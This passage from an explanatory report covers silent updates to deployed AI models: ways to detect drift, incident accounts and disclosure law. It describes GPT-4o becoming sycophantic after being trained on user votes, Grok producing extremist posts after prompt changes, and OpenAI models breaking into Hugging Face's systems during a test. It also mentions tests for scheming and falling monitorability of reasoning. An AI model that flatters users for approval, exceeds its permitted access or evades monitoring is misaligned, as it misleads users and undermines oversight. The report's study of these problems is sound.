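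Two other studies report changes in snapshots that were supposed to be fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly an AI evaluator influenced an agent that adapts to its feedback. With `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as the evaluator, the average score was about 1.2 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That claim is too strong. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same, but a software fault might also produce eight identical zeros.

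*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) contains better evidence about what might have changed. It retested a Claude 4.6 model under a fixed identifier and found that one component of the bias had halved while another stayed the same. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary medicine. In June it reasoned before answering in 59% of repeats, but in the closest later configuration it did so in all of them. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". The weights may well have stayed the same, as Anthropic promises, while the rules for when the model reasons changed.

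### Detecting changes from outside

Running a full benchmark every day would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect changes in a model. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word (or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method in which an auditor sends the single letter "x" many times and records these values for the first word of the reply. The auditor then compares the averages from two periods. To check whether a gap could be random, the auditor shuffles the results between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled results show a gap at least as large.

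The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model 100 algebra questions. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, for more than four months. Endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks changed 2.2 times a year on average, and those at Chutes, another host, 0.8 times.

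*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its replies alone. It does not rely on log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. The method uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply. At a temperature of zero, a model normally picks the same word every time, but with such a tie it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

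A simplified example shows why a few prompts are enough. Suppose an unchanged model starts its replies to each prompt with one of two words, each half of the time. Three replies to one prompt will then all start with the same word 25% of the time. The chance that this happens with all five of an auditor's prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so seeing it would be strong evidence that the model has changed.

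The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two more may be related to another entry in the same changelog. They did not match the other five changes to any announcement.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the full range of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. In controlled tests, the system detected changes to a model's version, its numerical precision and the software that runs it. The researchers also monitored one model at several providers and found some much more stable than others.

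These methods work best as a cheap way for an auditor to decide when to pay for a full set of safety tests. A change they detect may have no effect on anything in the model card, and they may miss some important changes. For example, a new filter that blocks only questions about explosives would probably not affect the reply to "x".

### Checks by businesses that use a model

A business needs to know whether an update will break its product, and a developer's card can't cover that. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that the business write down what the model must do, test each kind of risk separately, and adopt an update only if every result meets a set standard. For a coding assistant, the standards they suggest are that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, all structured data is in the right format, and there are no security violations.

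They tested the idea by running 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and login code was mostly stable from model to model, but several models failed at structured data. For example, one wrapped its output in extra information, which could stop other software from reading it. An average over all the prompts could have hidden these failures.

Standards like these are hard to set, as Chishti and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's database code passes 96% of the time in the long run. On a set of 100 independent tests, it would still fail to score above 95% more than a third of the time, so the business would keep investigating updates that had done no harm. Finding no security violations in 100 tests is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

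Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure may be due to chance and is weak evidence of such a change.

Such checks are most useful while the business can still refuse the update. If it requests a fixed snapshot, it can test the successor and stay with the old model until the provider retires it. If it uses an alias, its customers already have the update by the time a test fails, and the business can only rewrite its prompts or switch to another model. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose that businesses also report drift after updates as part of evaluating their systems, but they offer a framework and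 no measurements.

### How long a card's numbers stay valid

There is no standard period after which a card's results expire. In Facchini's study, Claude Fable 5.1 changed significantly over five weeks, while GPT-4.1 and the newer DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no significant change. The model served under the GPT-5 alias seems to have changed completely within two months.

The eight changes that monitoring found among 53 endpoints in 23 days amount to roughly 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random, an endpoint with that rate has about a 9% chance of going a year without one, and an endpoint with the lower rate of 0.8 a year has about a 45% chance. Both rates come largely from hosts of open-weight models, so they may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, and many of the changes may have been too small to affect a published score.

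Even when a model has a fixed identifier, a hospital or an auditor could therefore repeat a small part of the card's tests every month and after any announced change. They could run the full set if the scores changed by more than they normally vary between repeats on the same model. Developers could help by publishing this variation for each score.

Repeating the tests also requires the old model to remain available. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice. Its stated policy is to give six months' notice for such models, with exceptions for safety or legal compliance, and Facchini found no stated reason for the shorter period. Mistral also gave three months' notice for a model when its policy was six.

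Repeated tests can show a clear change in a model's answers without showing its cause. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a provider that substitutes another model from one that changes how it serves the same model. Researchers have good tools for detecting substitution. LLMmap, for example, can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy from their answers to eight questions. Changes within one model are harder to detect, and harder still to explain. New weights, a different system prompt, a stricter filter or a fault in the provider's software could each produce the same shift in answers. Facchini therefore claims only that the responses from `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` changed, not that OpenAI changed the model. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the provider's records of what it altered and when.

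## Reports of deployed updates that changed behaviour

After a few updates went badly wrong, developers published some of their own records, which give causes that outside testers could only have guessed at.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model much more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model pursues human approval above all, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers instead of improving the answers. The updated model flattered people and also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

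OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes how the company trained the update. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

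OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them, and each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can favour flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' votes score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the votes count for 30% of the total, the frank answer still wins, by 0.68 to 0.62. A second change, perhaps to the chatbot's memory, adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score. Without the votes, the frank answer still wins, by 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

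The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations of its behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the small number of people who tried it in a live A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

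The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it had just trained the model to earn better votes, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both the training and the test.

Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

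OpenAI had started the rollout on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It omits the new reward signal. The entry has a date and names GPT-4o, so the update was not quite silent, but readers could not have learned from it what to watch for.

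### What a reward report would have recorded

The GPT-4o system card dates from 2024, so it could not have covered a reward signal that OpenAI added in April 2025. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches", and it considered the April update fairly subtle. The release notes list five earlier updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. In the first entry, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the model's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem.

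The reward report template has several places for the missing information:

| Part of the template | What OpenAI could have written |
|---|---|
| Optimisation intent | Users' votes are now a performance metric, and they can favour agreeable answers |
| Implementation | How much the votes count relative to the primary reward signal |
| Evaluation validity | No test measures sycophancy, the A/B test relies partly on votes, and some testers think the model seems off |
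| Changelog | What changed on April 25, why, and what OpenAI expected to happen |

The implementation and changelog entries would mainly have helped explain the failure. Users who complained over that weekend could have linked the flattery to the votes a week before OpenAI publicly did. The entry on evaluation validity would have had a better chance of preventing the failure, because somebody would have had to write down before launch that OpenAI had no test for a risk it knew about.

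But OpenAI's staff already knew most of this. They had discussed sycophancy and heard from the testers, and they launched the update anyway. A document can stop a launch only if the company has agreed beforehand which entries will stop it. A reward report would probably have made this failure shorter and easier to understand without preventing it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations.

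OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned that audio quality might sometimes drop and that users might hear odd sounds resembling advertisements. The day before, it had withdrawn a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring software detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. The release notes have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the deployment. The missing entry doesn't prove that OpenAI made the change silently, since the same page lacks entries for the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

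A case from early 2026 looks more like a lapse. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning on two of its settings, and accidentally reduced it on a third, called Extended. People who had chosen Extended got less reasoning for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4. The release notes cover all of this under that date.

Other notes from 2026 are dated but brief. In February, March and May, OpenAI announced changes to the style of its Instant models, including fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Those entries describe improvements but no known weaknesses in the model's behaviour, so they only partly fulfil the promise.

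The promise to block launches is harder to check, but one decision in August 2026 seems at odds with it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update to ChatGPT, reports that the new model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. Online tests showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

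The decision may have been right, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult and OpenAI's 2025 examples of problems that would block a release did not include self-harm, which its safety tests already covered. But live tests give little reassurance about rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly and an update raises that rate by half, a trial with 100,000 conversations per model would find about 10 bad ones with the old model and 15 with the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. Readers did at least learn about the regression on the day of release.

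### What an addendum retests and what it carries over

OpenAI documents named releases much more fully than changes of style. When it released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, it published an update to the GPT-5 system card with new results on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, health, deception, bias and several other topics. OpenAI also repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities. Two outside organisations tested the model as well, Irregular on cyberattacks and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage.

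The addendum carries over most of the earlier cards' account of safeguards, including those against biological and chemical misuse. As a precaution, OpenAI also kept the earlier models' High rating in that area for GPT-5.2, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

OpenAI also reports some regressions in the GPT-5.2 card. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI attributed partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline that it said it would investigate. GPT-5.2 Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely to invent an answer when an image was missing, especially if the prompt demanded a strict format. A customer could act on any of these findings, for example by checking that images had uploaded. The card covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI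 may have run sycophancy tests without publishing them.

The addendum describes GPT-5.2 as it was in December. By mid-February, OpenAI had rewritten the personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant, updated its style, and twice cut the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The card's only dated addition, from April 24, 2026, reports that the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than that of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Thinking by then, so the finding came too late for many people choosing a model.

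An addendum can also reveal a weakness in the previous version. For its October 2025 update on conversations with people in distress, OpenAI created a difficult new test involving users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of GPT-5 Instant gave acceptable answers only 27% of the time, compared with 93% for the October version. On a similar test of emotional reliance, the figures were 51% and 98%. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August version, so a card published then could not have included these results. As with sycophancy, the offline tests had left out a problem that mattered to users. The addendum also reports a slight regression, with the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rising from 49% to 52%.

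Several updates in quick succession make addenda hard to follow. After the August 2026 update, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations used the August version, while ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, still used the July version. OpenAI identified each version by month in the card.

In October, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna in its free chatbot. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports, citing the update's card, that the score for avoiding emotional reliance among users under 18 fell from 0.927 to 0.734. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, three weeks later. A parent who had read about the lower score would also need to find that addendum.

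### Faults in serving an unchanged model

A model can also get worse without any new training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic attributed the problems to its infrastructure alone.

The first fault began on August 5, when the routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when engineers changed how they spread the load between servers and the share rose. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The software also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly.

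In late August, Anthropic introduced two more faults. A misconfiguration made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers. New code for choosing each next word also exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. This error sometimes excluded the most probable word from the choice. Engineers had removed a workaround that was hiding the error because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

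Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its scores barely changed. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average. If misrouted requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 90%, the overall success rate on a task would fall by only 0.24 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 4.8 points when 16% were. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic published its explanation on September 17.

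The faults were in the servers and the software around the model, so requesting a fixed snapshot would not have protected a customer. The choice of host made more difference, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. The next spring it had a similar problem in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

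| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What happened | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the tool less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so the model seemed forgetful | April 10 |
| April 16 | Told the model to keep most final answers to 100 words | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

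A message in the product explained the reasoning change. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

The API was unaffected, so a customer who repeated the system card's tests through it would have found nothing wrong, even though programmers using the same models in Claude Code had worse results. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

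### Changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok had three well-known failures in 2025 that the company traced to its instructions. In February, someone added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read the system prompt and found the line themselves. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

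On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to tighten its checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its system prompts on GitHub.

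These measures did not prevent a third failure. On July 7, an xAI update to code that fed into Grok brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok produced its "MechaHitler" posts. Someone reading the published prompt might not have found the problem, because the instructions came in through other code. A developer that publishes its system prompt should therefore publish the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds.

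Publishing prompts is still worthwhile. In February, users could see the exact words responsible instead of having to infer them from Grok's answers. But unless the company publishes each change in advance, people can check it only after it is in use.

xAI's explanations are difficult to verify. In both February and May it blamed someone acting without approval, and outsiders could not see who had approved what. In July, Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. The Grok team later gave the faulty update as the cause.

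### Failures that stay out of public view

Companies choose which figures to publish about their own failures. On September 9, 2025, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted Anthropic's notice that the first routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The fuller account eight days later added that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both can be true, because if each message has a 1% chance of being misrouted, a person who sends 36 messages has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But a reader of the first notice would have thought the problem much smaller.

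Most of these reports exist because users complained, so they over-represent failures that ordinary users notice and dislike, such as excessive flattery or Thai characters in an English answer. If an update made a model slightly more willing to help with a cyberattack, attackers would be the most likely to notice, and they have no reason to report it. Nobody can calculate from these incidents how often updates go wrong, because companies do not publish how many updates they make or how many they quietly reverse.

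Monitoring by the developer can catch some of what users don't report, as it did in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini after its monitoring software flagged an increase in certain content. OpenAI described the withdrawal in one sentence and didn't say what kind of content had been flagged, how large the increase was or how many people had used the snapshot.

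## What the law requires when a model is updated

Developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish about those failures, but the law now requires some documentation from companies that build large models. The European Union's rules took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. All three are fairly precise about what a developer must write when it releases a model, but much less precise about which later changes it must document.

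### What the European Union requires at release

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Article 53 requires providers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build the models into their own products. Article 55 adds safety duties for the most advanced models, which carry what the Act calls "systemic risk".

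Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed it scored slightly higher on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, a company that signs the Code must have its documentation ready when it puts a model on the market. It must update the documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including those in new versions of the same model. It must also keep every earlier version of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. If a company released a model in March 2027 and rewrote its documentation in 2030, it would have to keep the old documentation until March 2037.

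After an accident, an investigator could therefore compare what the company wrote before and after an update. But the rule covers only documents, not the models themselves, so a company could keep perfect records of a snapshot and still delete its weights, and nobody could then repeat the tests.

Companies can record the required information in the Code's *Model Documentation Form*. It has fields for the date of the last update, the document's version number and the names of the public versions it covers. Companies also describe what they designed the model to optimise for and why they made their main training choices, which is close to the "optimisation intent" part of a reward report. But the form has no field for test results, the reasons for an update or plans to retrain the model.

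### Who gets to see the European documents

The form marks each item for downstream companies, regulators or both. Companies that sign the Code give downstream companies their share without waiting for a request, while regulators have to ask:

| Information in the form | Downstream companies | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the versions covered | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes |
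| Types of source for the data, such as web pages or users | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | No | Yes |
| What the developer optimised the model for, and why | No | Yes |
| A secure hash or web endpoint that identifies the model | No | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | No | Yes |

The public gets the least information. Companies must publish contact details, and the Act separately requires a public summary of the training content. The Code only encourages them to publish anything else from the form.

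Withholding the hash from downstream companies seems like a mistake, because they are the ones who need to check which model they have. They can still request further information that they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. For example, a company building a medical assistant could ask which snapshot produced the safety results in a system card. The provider might refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, but a snapshot's name is hard to call a secret when customers already use it to request the model.

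### Safety reports for the most advanced models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out further duties for models with systemic risk. Each company writes a framework, a general policy for managing severe risks, and notifies the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, its safeguards have become materially less effective or a model's abilities have materially changed. Any update to the framework must include a changelog with a date, a version number and an explanation, but this changelog records changes to the company's policy, not to its models.

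The company also writes a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the report includes the model's versions and how their risks and safeguards differ, the system prompt, and a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable. The company must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. These are similar to the expiry conditions in the audit card proposal, except that the company reports them to a regulator.

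Companies commit to keeping the Model Report up to date, and they monitor the model after release partly to see whether the report needs an update. They also run "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a set interval or an increase in computing power. When they do a full assessment, they can save a lot of work by reusing any earlier parts they judge still appropriate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 addendum similarly reused the account of safeguards from earlier cards.

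The Code also partly addresses the contracts that discourage outside testing. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as at least as safe as a comparable one. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data. They normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But companies choose the evaluators using criteria they write and publish themselves, so a researcher with an ordinary API account may not benefit.

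### European enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

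The EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Gao reports no such delay for general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and writes that it now expects providers to have drafted their documentation. His company, Prighter, represents providers. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Enforcement so far appears to have involved questions but no fines.

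A regulator can make only limited use of a right to request documents if it does not know what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead members on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Downstream companies can also use one of these channels to report a provider whose documentation is inadequate.

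### California's transparency report

California relies much more on publication. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update can bring a model under the law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. If the developer then uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model.

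A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps their safety frameworks required. They can include all this in a system card or model card.

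These requirements are much weaker than those in the original model card template. A developer does not have to name a snapshot, describe the training data or report results for different groups of people. It also does not have to publish a new report when it discovers that an old one was wrong, although the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This gives them a lot of freedom, but the state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. For example, a developer that promised a new report after every change to its model's weights could be penalised for skipping one.

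A large developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework itself must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law does not define this term either.

State officials receive some information that the public does not. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Downstream companies have no special right to information and must rely on the public report. Developers can redact that report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

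Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. It does not have to review the phrase "substantially modified", even though most decisions about updates will depend on it.

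### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law, with a few important differences. As of December 2026, the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing threshold, transparency report contents and trigger for a new or "substantially modified" model as California's law. As in California, large developers write their own test for a substantial modification, but New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they apply it. A framework that merely promised a new report after "significant" changes would therefore be easier to challenge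 in New York.

New York also gives regulators more discretion to clarify the definition. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and consider additional publication requirements, so it could, for example, require a report for every retrained model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to this office within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

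Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, listing the company's owners, addresses and contacts. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if that information materially changes. Retraining a model does not require an early renewal.

Both state laws apply to whoever trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other developers' models. A cloud company could therefore change how it serves someone else's model without having to publish a report.

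### How large a change has to be

The texts use different tests:

| Text | What leads to new documentation | How precise the test is |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Documentation Form | A "relevant" change in the information on the form | Fairly clear for items on the form, but other changes may not count |
| EU Code, Model Report | A change that affects whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable | Depends on the company's own risk assessment |
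| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a "substantially modified version" | Each large developer writes its own test |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Each large developer writes its own test in detail, and the state can add rules |

The Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for substantial modification, based on computing power. But Abraham and Bucknall note that it mainly covers fine-tuning and misses many changes to the rest of a deployed system. A business that modifies another company's model and becomes the provider of the new version has to document only its own modification, so its customers would also need the original developer's documents.

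Three invented updates show how these tests work. Suppose it is February 2027, when the New York law is in force, and a large company sells a chatbot in all three places. The company has signed the EU Code and trained the chatbot's model with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose the company fine-tunes the model on its users' conversations to make it friendlier. It must update the form if this changes the list of versions, the data sources or the description of training. The figure for computing power may stay the same. If the fine-tuning takes 10²⁴ operations, the total rises from 2.40 × 10²⁶ to 2.41 × 10²⁶, and the AI Office only requires two significant figures. Downstream companies would learn that there was a new version trained on user data, but not that the company had optimised it for friendliness.

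In California and New York, whether an updated model needs a new report depends on how the company's framework defines a substantial modification. If it means a large increase in dangerous abilities, an update that made a chatbot friendlier would probably not need a report. Even if it did, the required risk summaries cover only catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could comply fully without mentioning that an update had made its model sycophantic, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

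If the company changes the system prompt to tell the chatbot to stop suggesting that users see a doctor, the form may need no update, because it has no field for the system prompt. The Model Report includes the prompt, so the AI Office's copy would be out of date. It is less clear whether the company would have to correct it promptly, because bad medical advice to individual users may not change the company's assessment of systemic risk. Under the Code, though, such assessments should take account of the software around a model.

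The state laws probably would not require a report, since the trained model is the same and both laws define a frontier model by its training. Both also define an AI model as a "machine-based system", which a lawyer could argue includes its instructions, but that argument seems weak unless the company's own framework covers system prompts.

**Lower numerical precision.** The company starts to store the weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 to save money. The parameter count on the form stays the same. If customers download the model, the company would need to update the hash on the form, because the new files have a different one. If they use an API, the company can enter the service's web address instead, which may not change. The form could then remain accurate even though some of the model's answers were different. The company would need to update the Model Report if the change made the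 safeguards materially weaker, but it would have to test the model to find out.

In California and New York, the company could reasonably say that it had not substantially modified the model. If a separate hosting company made the change, neither state would require a report from the host.

### The dispute over stricter definitions

The case for a stricter definition is that a company has an obvious reason to decide its own update is too small to report. It may also misjudge an update in good faith. OpenAI considered the April 2025 update to GPT-4o fairly subtle, so it probably would not have called the new model substantially modified. A vague test is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that a change was substantial before it could penalise a company for not reporting it.

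Supporters of flexible definitions can reply that developers know their systems better than legislators do, and that any fixed threshold will be wrong for some changes. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but one sentence in a system prompt may change a chatbot's behaviour more than a week of fine-tuning. A state could also revise a developer's published test faster than it could amend a law, but only if it had the power, as New York's office may have.

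Strict rules could also delay urgent fixes. When OpenAI realised that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. If the law had required a full report before or with every prompt change, OpenAI would have had to break the law or leave the faulty version running while staff wrote the report. Companies might also hold back small safety improvements until the next major release to avoid the paperwork.

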